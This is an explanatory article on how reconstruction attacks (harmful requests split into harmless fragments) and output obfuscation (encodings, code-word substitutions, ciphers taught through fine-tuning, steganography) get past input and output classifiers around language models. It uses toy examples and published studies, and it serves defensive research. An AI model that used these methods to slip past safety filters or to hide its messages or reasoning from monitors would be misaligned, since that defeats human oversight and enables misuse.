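# How reconstruction and output obfuscation get past input and output classifiers on language models

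## What input and output classifiers do, and what counts as breaking them

Developers train large language models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, above all for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get the help anyway. Some developers therefore put separate filters around their strongest models. An input classifier is a model that scores the user's prompt for harm, and an output classifier scores the answer, usually while the language model is still writing it. The language model between them is called the guarded model.

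Anthropic researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) that their filters had missed two classes of attack. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces within one prompt and have the guarded model put them together. In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the guarded model to word a harmful answer so that it looks harmless. Both depend on how work is divided between the filters.

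### Why refusal training is not enough

Refusal training changes the guarded model itself, but its coverage is incomplete. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried early on to train away harmful behaviour using attacks that had worked, but the training did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with refusal training but no filters, blocked only 14% of the jailbreaks in their automated test. The test set was deliberately hard, so this figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds, but it does show that refusal training left many of these attacks for another layer to catch.

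A classifier has a narrower job than the model it guards because it only has to judge text, and a developer can retrain it against a new attack without changing that model. It also adds redundancy, since a prompt has to get past the model's own training and two filters. Sharma and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese in the hope that their holes do not line up. How much the stacking helps depends on whether the layers fail on different prompts. OpenAI gives this as its reason for training the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship.

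### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a developer has forbidden all help with baking sourdough bread, and a user asks how to keep a starter alive. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and returns a score, in effect a probability that the request is harmful. If the score is too high, the service refuses. Otherwise the guarded model starts to respond, though it may still refuse.

If the model does answer, it produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier updates its score, which estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the text so far. "Mix flour and water" might score low, since many permitted recipes could start that way. A few sentences later, when the answer includes a feeding schedule, the score rises and the service cuts the answer off.

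Sharma and colleagues required their output classifier to work on unfinished answers, because chat users expect to see text as the model writes it. This is harder than classifying a finished answer, and the user keeps any text shown before the classifier stops the answer. To measure how much harmful text leaks this way, they took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and truncated the blocked ones at the token where the classifier's score first crossed its threshold. In 117 cases, a little over 1%, the text already shown was harmful.

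The blocking rule fits on one line. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, and τ for a threshold. The service releases the full answer only if

s_in(x) < τ_in and max over t of s_out(y₁ … y_t) < τ_out.

The maximum is used because the service stops as soon as one token's score crosses the threshold, and harmless text after that point cannot restart it. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by first comparing the score at every position with the label of the whole answer, then gradually shifting to the highest score so far over the first three quarters of training. They made the shift gradual because the maximum alone gives a learning signal at only one position and can make training unstable.

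The second condition does not include the prompt x because the output classifier never receives it. The input classifier never receives the answer, so neither classifier has all the text needed to interpret an answer that makes sense only alongside its prompt. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a coded language or ask for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. The defence then depended on the input classifier recognising such prompts before the model answered, so Anthropic later moved to an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and answer together.

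### What a threshold costs

A classifier produces scores, and someone has to decide which score is too high. Suppose eight people send prompts to the service that forbids sourdough. Four are attackers, whose prompts score 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30. The other four are innocent. A home brewer's question about yeast scores 0.60, a question about freezing pizza dough scores 0.35, and the other two prompts score 0.10 and 0.05.

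| Threshold | Attackers caught, of 4 | Innocent users blocked, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks, but it also blocks the brewer and then the pizza cook. No threshold blocks all four attackers and allows both the brewer and the cook, because the scores overlap. Only a better classifier, one that scores the brewer lower or the cleverest attacker higher, would improve this tradeoff.

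On a real service, legitimate users far outnumber attackers, so the refusal rate (the share of traffic that the classifiers block) mostly reflects false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, a refusal rate of 0.38% would mean 38 blocked conversations in every 10,000, and at most one of them would be an attack.

Developers choose thresholds that limit false alarms. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false alarms under fixed ceilings, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers in their first comparison to refuse 0.1% of WildChat before comparing how well they resisted attack. A robustness figure means very little without a limit on false alarms,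 because a filter that refuses everything can't be broken.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The system that Sharma and colleagues described in early 2025 has since been replaced, but later systems followed its basic approach. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is forbidden and what is allowed. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The allowed list matters as much as the forbidden one, because without it the classifiers learn to refuse anything that seems related to chemistry.

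A language model without refusal training used these rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and answers. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of existing ones, and added ordinary harmless conversations. Then they fine-tuned smaller language models on all of this data. The method is fast because a developer can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data, without anyone collecting examples by hand.

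In the automated test, Anthropic ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, though the rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. These results are good, but the prompts were fixed in advance. Some used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, but no attacker was changing the prompts in response to refusals.

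Refusal rates have since fallen. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic for their own later version of the two-classifier design.

OpenAI runs classifiers too. Cunningham and colleagues cite its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches a dangerous topic such as biology, and a slower one that uses more compute examines only the conversations that do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusal training, system-level safety classifiers and offline detection as successive layers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Some of these classifiers, which OpenAI added with GPT-5.6, read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). OpenAI concedes that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive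 security work.

### How testers measure success

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer. This rate depends on which attempts are counted. The 86% above comes only from prompts that a model without refusal training had answered harmfully. On a random sample of prompts from human attackers, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude with refusal training alone gave harmful answers only about 14% of the time. Even a model with no refusal training did so only about 16% of the time on the same sample, probably because many participants had reworded their questions until they no longer asked for the forbidden information. On that sample, the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%.

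An attacker who tries many times can have a high chance of success even if each attempt rarely works. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure only illustrates the risk. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its tests of the model on its own, which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

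Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how harmful the answer is, since a vague or garbled reply is of little use. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each test question, then used its answers to list the details a useful reply would contain. The rubric score is the number of those details that a grading model finds in an attacker's result. If the unguarded model averages eight details on the sourdough question, an answer with four gets half that score, which was the usual threshold for success.

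The rubric is known to be flawed because a long, rambling answer can earn points through length alone, and textbook background can match the list without giving anyone practical help.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain, not just one, and draws out detailed, specific information. It effectively gives the attacker a model with no safeguards. They worry most about universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon would need one. A novice cannot check whether a scientific answer is right, so the answers have to be dependable, and building a weapon takes many steps, so the novice needs many answers.

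Sharma and colleagues estimate how much the classifiers reduce an attacker's chance of completing a project, using a deliberately crude model in which every step must succeed. A step works 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. An attacker with a universal jailbreak gets full detail at every step. An attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail at 60% of steps and half detail at the rest, which is roughly what their most successful tester managed. That attacker's chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the first attacker finishes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and the second about 7% (0.77¹⁰). For fifty steps, Sharma and colleagues put the median reduction at about a hundred-thousandfold.

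That result depends mostly on the assumption that the steps are independent, which the researchers admit is unrealistic because a novice whose step fails can go back and ask again. This weakens the specific number more than the general argument. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology, where it expects that a threat actor would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. On cyberattacks, it prioritizes broadly reusable jailbreaks but also tracks single failures that unlock a consequential step. That exception seems right, because someone who can already do every other step needs only one successful answer.

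Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. This category falls between a lucky answer and a universal jailbreak. Because testers send far more queries to some systems than to others, the researchers divide the number of such attacks by the number of queries. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 queries against the two-classifier design, or roughly one per 53,000.

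### Two human tests of the first system

People put the first Constitutional Classifiers through two large tests, with different outcomes.

The earlier one was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part over two months, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They estimate the effort at 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, hence the paper's cautious "over 3,000 hours". Participants sent in 113 reports. None got all ten questions answered, even at half detail. Nine got more than six answered at that level, and some of those might have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities under the later definition. However, the researchers think many high-scoring answers exploited the rubric and were less useful than their scores suggest.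 One report looked universal at first, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer.

The system in that test was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a product anyone could sell. The result shows that filters can withstand motivated attackers for months when false alarms hardly matter, but not that a usable filter can.

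The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. For five days nobody passed all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline. (Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of January 2026, places the universal jailbreak in a "bug bounty program"; the 2025 account makes clear that it came from the public challenge.)

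The questions and the participants had changed as well, so the laxer threshold may not explain all of the difference. Participants in the challenge also had an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, although on a live service it could have patched them as attacks came in. Both conditions favoured the attackers. Still, the most successful strategies Anthropic listed included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier, and replacing harmful keywords with innocuous ones.

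## Reconstruction attacks: a harmful request spread over harmless pieces

A reconstruction attack hides a harmful request by splitting it into pieces of text that look harmless on their own. A single prompt contains both the pieces and a rule for joining them, and the guarded model must be able to apply the rule. Every word can stay readable, whereas the ciphers and swapped keywords that worked in the 2025 challenge changed how a text looked.

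Cunningham and colleagues illustrate reconstruction attacks with a prompt that looks like a request to analyse a computer program. Several of the program's functions each return a fragment of a sentence, and an unrelated function is mixed in with them. The fragments form a forbidden question when joined in the right order, and the prompt tells the model to assemble and answer it. The prompt also asks for the answer in an odd format to get past the output classifier. Programmers routinely ask models what a piece of code returns, so neither the code nor a request to trace it marks the prompt as an attack.

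### Why the input classifier misses it

A hypothetical library has an assistant that answers questions about books but must never reveal how a certain novel ends. A patron asks whether the heroine, Marta, marries the ferryman in the last chapter, and the input classifier blocks the question. The patron then pastes in four catalogue cards and asks the assistant to form a question from one detail on each card and answer it. The scores below are invented.

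| Text | Score for harm |
|---|---|
| Card naming Marta | 0.06 |
| Card naming the ferryman | 0.08 |
| Card from a display on weddings in fiction | 0.05 |
| Card from a guide to writing last chapters | 0.14 |
| Another patron: "Is there a film of the novel?" | 0.07 |
| Another patron: "How many chapters does it have?" | 0.10 |
| Another patron: "Who is the ferryman?" | 0.17 |
| The joined question | 0.94 |

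A threshold of 0.50 blocks the joined question but lets all four cards through. Blocking just one card would be enough to stop the prompt, but even the highest-scoring card is blocked only at a threshold of 0.14 or lower, which also blocks the patron who asks who the ferryman is. A threshold low enough to block all four cards also blocks all three of the other patrons.

With the sourdough prompts, a better classifier could have distinguished the attackers from the innocent users. A classifier that scores the cards one at a time can't do that here, because a card about weddings is the same whoever sends it, and a low score is correct.

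Combining the scores doesn't work either. If each score were an independent chance of harm, the chance that at least one card is harmful would be 1 − (0.94 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.86), or about 0.29. But an innocent patron who pastes a reading list of forty cards, each scoring 0.05, would get 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.87, because the combined score depends mostly on how much text a person pastes.

In symbols, write f₁ to fₙ for the pieces, C for the joining rule, s for the harm score and τ for the threshold. The attacker looks for pieces such that

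s(fᵢ) < τ for every i, but s(C(f₁, …, fₙ)) ≥ τ.

Checking each piece separately does not determine whether the combined request is harmful. The harm is in the combined request, so a filter can find it only by reassembling the pieces.

An input classifier reads the whole prompt at once, including the pieces and the instruction for joining them, so it could reconstruct the harmful question. But it has to do the same joining as the guarded model, and it is usually a smaller model. In the two-classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the input classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, which guarded the larger Claude Sonnet 3.7. The guarded model can also write out intermediate steps before answering, while the classifier has to score the prompt directly.

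The classifier could instead flag the instruction to join the pieces, without working out what the pieces mean. Anthropic's training against prompts that set up a coded language already pushes it toward doing this, and this probably works when the joining rule is strange enough. But many joining rules are ordinary. People ask models to merge notes, fill in forms and combine spreadsheet columns, and a filter that blocked all of these requests would have an unacceptable refusal rate.

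### Joining the pieces and judging the result

A classifier must both recover the question from its pieces and recognise that it is forbidden. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on both tasks. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and presented each one either outright or as fragments that together implied it. Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction. Some prompts contained little besides the fragments, while others scattered them through up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books. A grading model counted a response as unsafe only if it fully met the harmful request.

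The models responded safely to an average of 100% of the short prompts and 95% of the longest ones when the harmful request appeared outright. When they had to infer it from fragments, the averages fell to 52–60% for the short prompts, depending on how the fragments fitted together, and to 40–45% for the longest.

Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same ways, and GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, recovered their meaning in 95% to 100% of cases at every prompt length. Difficulty joining the fragments therefore does not explain the drop in safe responses. With harmful requests in the most demanding arrangement, the model responded safely only 40% of the time in the longest prompts. Judging by its written reasoning in prompts of 16,000 tokens, it put the fragments together without recognising the result as harmful in 72.7% of responses at the lowest reasoning setting and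 13.0% at the highest. The researchers caution that these traces cannot establish that better recognition is the only reason more reasoning helped.

The experiment tested the models' own refusals, so it bears on classifiers only indirectly. A classifier only has to judge harm and is trained only for that, so it may do that part of the task better. But it is usually smaller and has less room to reason, which helped the models in this experiment. The models also varied widely around the averages. In the longest prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 responded safely to 75% to 82% of the fragmented requests, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 2% to 14%. Even these models date from late 2025.

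Extra safety training helped, but as with the thresholds discussed earlier, it also led to more refusals of harmless prompts. One method raised a small model's average score on fragmented requests from 34.2% to 82.3%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2%.

This problem also occurs with images. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, a 2024 benchmark for models that read images, pairs images and texts that are safe separately but unsafe together. It lists integration, which means combining the image and text into one understanding, among the abilities a model needs to notice the danger.

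The attacker has a difficulty too, because the guarded model must still recover the request that the classifier is meant to miss. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak*, found that hiding a request more thoroughly eventually destroys the information a model needs to recover it. A more capable guarded model presumably eases this constraint, since it can recover the request from less information, though the extra work of joining the pieces may still make its answer worse.

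### Attacks that resemble reconstruction

The library patron could instead write the whole question in a cipher. The forbidden request would then be in one place, and a filter that could decode it would have the whole request. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) classifies recombined fragments as jailbreaks that overload the model's attention, and puts ciphers in a separate family of encodings. The paper also counts words broken up by punctuation as encoding, although the letters could be described as pieces and "ignore the dots" as the rule for joining them. That choice seems sensible, because the letters stay in order and side by side, and a filter can recover the word just by stripping the punctuation.

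The patron could also use gradual escalation, starting with the first chapter and moving forward a little with each message until the assistant describes the last. Each message builds on the assistant's earlier answers, and by the end the request may be fairly explicit. A filter that reads one message at a time can still misjudge it, because a short follow-up may mean almost nothing without the rest of the conversation. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier of this kind, calls some such messages "genuinely impossible to classify" on their own. Not all researchers separate gradual escalation from reconstruction. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) counts attacks spread over several turns as payload splitting, an older name for reconstruction.

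The patron could also use a decomposition attack, asking several innocent questions separately, such as who is on the ferry in the final scene and who has started wearing a ring, and then working out the ending at home. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as one in which the sub-requests together accomplish the harmful aim but none does so alone. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the sub-requests fall in separate sessions with no shared context, so a filter that checks only one session never has the evidence it needs. In a reconstruction attack, by contrast, the prompt contains everything needed to find the forbidden question.

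These distinctions help somewhat with detection. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues in which a jailbreak had succeeded and asked whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attempts without their classification of jailbreaks and 78.0% with it. The sample is small and covers every kind of jailbreak, so the result doesn't show how much the description of recombined fragments contributed.

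### A document that becomes harmful when summarised

The definition is harder to apply when nobody states a question. Suppose the patron uploads three hundred pages of notes from a reading group and asks for a one-page summary. No single note gives away the ending. One member mentions a ring, another says the ferry has a new name, and a third is sorry that Marta never goes back to her father's house. The assistant combines these details and writes that Marta marries the ferryman.

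This case probably still counts as a reconstruction attack, because the pieces are harmless and the guarded model joins them. The instruction to "summarise" doesn't identify which pieces matter or explain how they fit together, but the closing instruction in the experiment by Fu and colleagues was just as neutral. In their most demanding arrangement, the models had to supply a linking idea that no fragment stated. The attacker can evidently leave the model to work out part of how the pieces fit together.

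*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, also describes summarising pieces together as a way of joining them. In its example, an applicant scatters fragments of a hidden instruction through the sections of a CV, and a hiring assistant that summarises the CV combines them into a command and obeys it. The reading group's notes combine into a fact rather than a command, but Anthropic's description of reconstruction attacks is broad enough to cover both, since it refers to breaking up "harmful information".

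If somebody planted the notes so that a summary would reveal the ending, this differs from a reconstruction attack only in how the request is worded, whereas if the reading group simply wrote them, it is an accident. The classifier receives the same text in both cases, so it has to decide whether the joined result is forbidden, regardless of who arranged the pieces. Knowing the purpose can help an investigator sort cases afterwards.

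Splitting a long input into chunks can help a filter catch a passage that is harmful by itself, but it can also make reconstruction harder to detect. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compares filters that read the whole input with filters that read it in chunks, using prompts in which a harmful passage sits among three harmless news items. Chunking makes sense for these prompts because one chunk will contain most of the harm and little else. Chunking the reading group's notes would separate the ring from the ferry, so the filter would find nothing harmful in any chunk.

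### From payload splitting to reconstruction

Splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces is an older idea than Anthropic's classifiers. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which reports on a public prompt-hacking competition, calls it payload splitting and traces another name, "fragmentation concatenation attack", to 2022. In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (2023), Kang, Li and colleagues borrowed the technique from computer security, where attackers break malicious code into smaller parts that don't set off the defences individually. They argued that it also works on models trained to follow instructions because these models have become similar enough to ordinary programs. Such a model can store text under a name, join two texts and carry out steps in order, all of which are useful to ordinary users too. The technique got past OpenAI's then-current filters in most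 of their test scenarios.

By early 2024, splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces was an established attack in the literature. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) lists payload splitting among the known attacks. *DrAttack* (2024) proposes splitting and reassembly as a separate category of jailbreak, which it calls "decomposition-based", although the guarded model does the reassembly. The technique was several years old when Anthropic reported that it still got past classifiers trained specifically against jailbreaks.

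Kang and colleagues extended the comparison with programs to argue that filtering the input can do only so much "without first running the LLM", because the only way to find out what a sufficiently complex program will do is to run it. The comparison is loose because it rests on the halting problem, the proven result that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A chatbot's answer has a maximum length, and the developer can always let the model write it. The argument is stronger when applied to the amount of computation needed, since a filter may have to do much of the same processing as the model it guards to work out what the pieces add up to.

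### What becomes visible once the model answers

One objection to this account is that the developer is going to run the guarded model anyway, so a filter can check its output as well as the prompt. However well the prompt hides the question, the answer has to address it. If the library assistant begins by restating that the patron wants to know whether Marta marries the ferryman, it has written out the text that scored 0.94, and the filter can catch what the input classifier missed.

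Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks tended to become detectable after the model started responding, because the model often reassembled the fragments in ways that resembled the ciphers Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block. They give no figure for how often this happened.

The objection is therefore largely right about reconstruction on its own. Reconstruction gets a harmful request past the input classifier, but in a two-classifier system a plainly worded harmful answer still has to pass the output classifier. This explains the odd formatting in the codebase illustration. When the researchers measured how much such attacks harm a model's performance, they chose two attacks that also combined scattered requests with disguised answers.

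Still, the model doesn't have to restate the question. The library assistant could join the cards and reply only "Yes, she does", which gives away the ending but would look harmless to an output classifier that wasn't given the cards. Few dangerous requests can be answered that briefly. Detailed instructions have to name materials and steps, so an attacker who wants them must also get the model to disguise its output.

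## Output obfuscation: an answer that looks harmless without its question

In output obfuscation, a user gets the model to disguise its answer and then decodes it. A library patron would have to do this to get the assistant to retell the whole last chapter rather than just answer "yes".

### Readable encodings and keyed substitutions

Cunningham and colleagues use "output obfuscation" for two different techniques. One is encoding, which changes how a text is written but not what it means. Base64, for example, is a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone who recognises it can recover the original text without knowing what the user asked. The researchers note that many disguises can be decoded without the prompt in this way. The answer in their codebase illustration is also legible on its own, despite its odd format.

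Substitution keeps the text in ordinary English but changes what some words refer to. In Anthropic's tests, attackers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so an answer about dangerous chemistry read like one about cooking. Other attackers used metaphors and riddles. Their prompts set out which innocent terms stood for which dangerous concepts, and the answers used the innocent terms.

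Some disguises fall between the two. A prompt might define a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another. The key is then in the prompt, but a codebreaker can solve a long answer without it, because each replacement letter appears as often as the English letter it stands for. The important question is therefore whether the answer alone contains enough information to recover its meaning. Anthropic describes outputs that appear harmless to a classifier that checks only the output. That description fits substitutions better than encodings, because a block of base64 looks unreadable rather than harmless.

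### Why the output classifier misses a substitution

The library forbids its assistant to reveal the ending of one novel, but the assistant may discuss any other book, including *Pride and Prejudice*, in which Elizabeth Bennet marries Mr Darcy. A patron asks the assistant to call Marta "Elizabeth" and the ferryman "Darcy", and then to say how Marta's story ends. The assistant replies, "Elizabeth marries Darcy at the end."

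The output classifier receives only this sentence, and the assistant gives the same sentence to patrons who ask about Jane Austen. The classifier must therefore give both answers the same score, and either block both or release both. With a threshold set to limit false alarms, it releases both.

Suppose the assistant gives this answer 500 times in a year, with these invented counts:

| What the prompt did | Answers | Answers that reveal the forbidden ending |
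|---|---|---|
| Asked how *Pride and Prejudice* ends | 480 | 0 |
| Renamed the couple in another permitted novel, for a quiz or a parody | 15 | 0 |
| Renamed Marta and the ferryman | 5 | 5 |

The probability of harm given the answer alone is 5/500, or 0.01. Blocking the sentence would catch all five disguised answers but also block 495 harmless ones, or 99 for each disguised answer. Given the question as well, the probability is 1 for the last row and 0 for the others, so a classifier that correctly interpreted both the question and the answer could block only the five disguised answers.

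In the earlier notation, with x for the prompt and y for the answer,

P(harm | y) = Σₓ P(x | y) × P(harm | x, y).

The left side is the best estimate anyone can make from the answer alone. It's an average over all the prompts that could have led to that answer, weighted by how often each one does. In the library, this is 0.96 × 0 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The harmful cases barely raise the average because the innocent prompts are so much more common.

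The input classifier has the opposite problem, since it receives the key but not the answer. If it blocked every prompt that renamed a novel's characters, it would stop all five attackers, but also the 15 patrons writing quizzes and parodies, and anyone else who renamed characters for a different purpose and got a different answer. Anthropic's training against coded language did not stop the "food flavorings" attacks. A prompt that renames things may not look much like a code, because people also rename things in games, stories and anonymised documents.

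Cooking is a good disguise for chemistry partly because the classifiers have to allow it. The permitted topics that Sharma and colleagues published for their 2025 system include the chemistry of cooking and baking, the compounds in food and drink, and the chemistry of perfumes. A low score is correct for nearly all conversations about flavourings.

### Odd wording as a clue

Disguised answers often sound strange, and a developer could train a classifier to detect this. This works fairly well for encodings, since a developer can block base64 without decoding it, provided few legitimate users need it. Sharma and colleagues took this approach when they prompted an ordinary language model to act as an output classifier, for comparison with their trained ones. They instructed it to flag any answer in a cipher, whatever the content, and any answer it could not interpret at all.

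The same instructions treat substitutions differently. They say that an innocent-looking cake recipe could stand for something dangerous, but tell the model to let it pass if nothing about it seems strange. This rule is sensible for a classifier that can't see the prompt, but it lets through any substitution that reads naturally.

Careless substitutions don't read naturally. If an answer says to handle a flavouring in a way that no cook would, the classifier can detect the odd wording. Suppose the library's 500 answers now vary in wording, and 80% of the disguised ones and 2% of the innocent ones sound odd. Blocking the odd answers stops four of the five disguised ones and about ten of the 495 innocent ones. The probability of harm given an odd answer is then about 4/14, or 0.29, and the number of innocent answers blocked per disguised one falls from 99 to about 2.5. This improvement would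 shrink if attackers found more natural wording. Many innocent users also ask for riddles, fables and role-play, which are supposed to sound odd.

There is only weak evidence that odd wording makes disguised answers easier to detect. Sharma and colleagues were surprised to find that their output classifiers did better on attacks built with unfamiliar techniques than on familiar ones. They suggest that the unfamiliar attacks more often made the guarded model's answers worse, and that these poorer answers looked more suspicious. But they also point out that the techniques were unfamiliar only to the input classifier, because the output classifier never receives prompts. The result also doesn't distinguish encodings from substitutions.

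### What a better output classifier could fix

A stronger output classifier would probably catch most readable encodings, because the meaning is already in the answer and language models can often recover it. Sharma and colleagues had a prompted model turn base64 and other disguised answers back into plain English before grading jailbreaks in their automated test. They also trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones resisted attacks better.

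In the two-classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues attacked, the output classifier was even smaller than the input classifier. Some obfuscated answers may have got past it because it was weak, rather than because it wasn't given the prompt. The researchers do not report how many successful attacks used encodings and how many used substitutions, so it's hard to tell how much a stronger classifier would have helped.

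A stronger model would not help catch a short substituted answer. The library's 0.01 is the score a perfect output classifier would give, one that uses the exact rate at which each kind of prompt leads to the sentence. More training could bring a real classifier closer to 0.01, but the sentence would still pass.

Longer answers are harder to disguise because innocent conversations are less likely to contain the same words. If the assistant retells the whole last chapter, "Elizabeth" will wear a ring on a ferry with a new name, which never happens in Austen. A classifier with broad knowledge of literature could identify the novel despite the new names. Each added detail rules out more of the innocent prompts that could have produced the answer, so P(harm | y) rises from 0.01 towards 1.

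This matters for dangerous requests because useful technical answers tend to be long. A strong output classifier might recognise a procedure from the order of its steps even if the answer renamed every chemical. The attacker would then have to get the guarded model to disguise the steps too, which is a harder task. So the missing-context argument is strongest for short answers and for riddles that replace most of the vocabulary, and weaker for long instructions with only a few words swapped.

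Current classifiers may also rely too heavily on individual words. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied linear probes, which are very small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations instead of text. They found that a few high-scoring words could dominate a probe's overall score, causing false alarms when experts used sensitive terms innocently. The same weakness would presumably help an attacker who swaps those words for harmless ones. Their alternative flags an exchange only when several stretches of text provide evidence of harm, and it improved detection by 35.55% over strong earlier probes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But these probes use the whole exchange, so the gain doesn't show how much an output classifier could improve without seeing the prompt.

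Anthropic's later exchange classifier has the missing context, because it receives "food flavorings" together with the definition.

### Hidden messages in ordinary text

Output obfuscation resembles steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary text. Suppose the library assistant used steganography and recommended three books whose titles begin with Y, E and S. The patron would get a real reading list with an answer about Marta hidden in it. The code names work differently, because the sentence about Elizabeth and Darcy is itself the forbidden answer with the names changed, not a separate text that hides it.

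The reading list also counts as output obfuscation if the patron's prompt asked for those initials, and in that case the service has the key in the prompt. If the patron and the assistant shared the scheme some other way, a filter could check the whole exchange and still find only book recommendations.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) measures hidden communication by comparing how much an informed receiver and an outside monitor can each extract from the same text. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaced pairs of characters. With 3,000 or more training examples, the fine-tuned model recovered more from its ciphered reasoning than any monitor did. With 2,000 examples, it had not learned the cipher reliably, and monitors based on ordinary GPT-4.1 did better. By this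 measure, the library's output classifier is at a large disadvantage to the patron, but the developer can remove most of that disadvantage by giving the classifier the prompt too.

### Models fine-tuned to use a cipher

That remedy fails if the key is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Some developers let customers fine-tune a private copy of a model on their own examples. An attacker can use harmless examples to teach the copy a cipher, then add harmful examples written in it. The copy will then answer forbidden questions, with both question and answer in the cipher. The key is now in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so an unmodified classifier may be unable to read either side of the conversation.

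*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for defences against this attack. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on harmless tasks and on seven ciphers. Five ciphers replaced individual characters, which produced obvious gibberish, and two hid the message in harmless-looking verse. They then measured how often different monitors flagged harmful questions in each cipher.

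| Monitor | Five character ciphers | Two verse ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A Claude Sonnet model prompted to watch for ciphers | 100% | 45.8% and 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model, prompted to check its own input | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4% and 88.5% |
| Linear probe | 96.8–100% | 99.3% and 100% |

Claude's results support the earlier distinction between odd and natural wording. Claude caught every message that looked like gibberish, but missed about a fifth of the messages in one verse cipher and more than half in the other.

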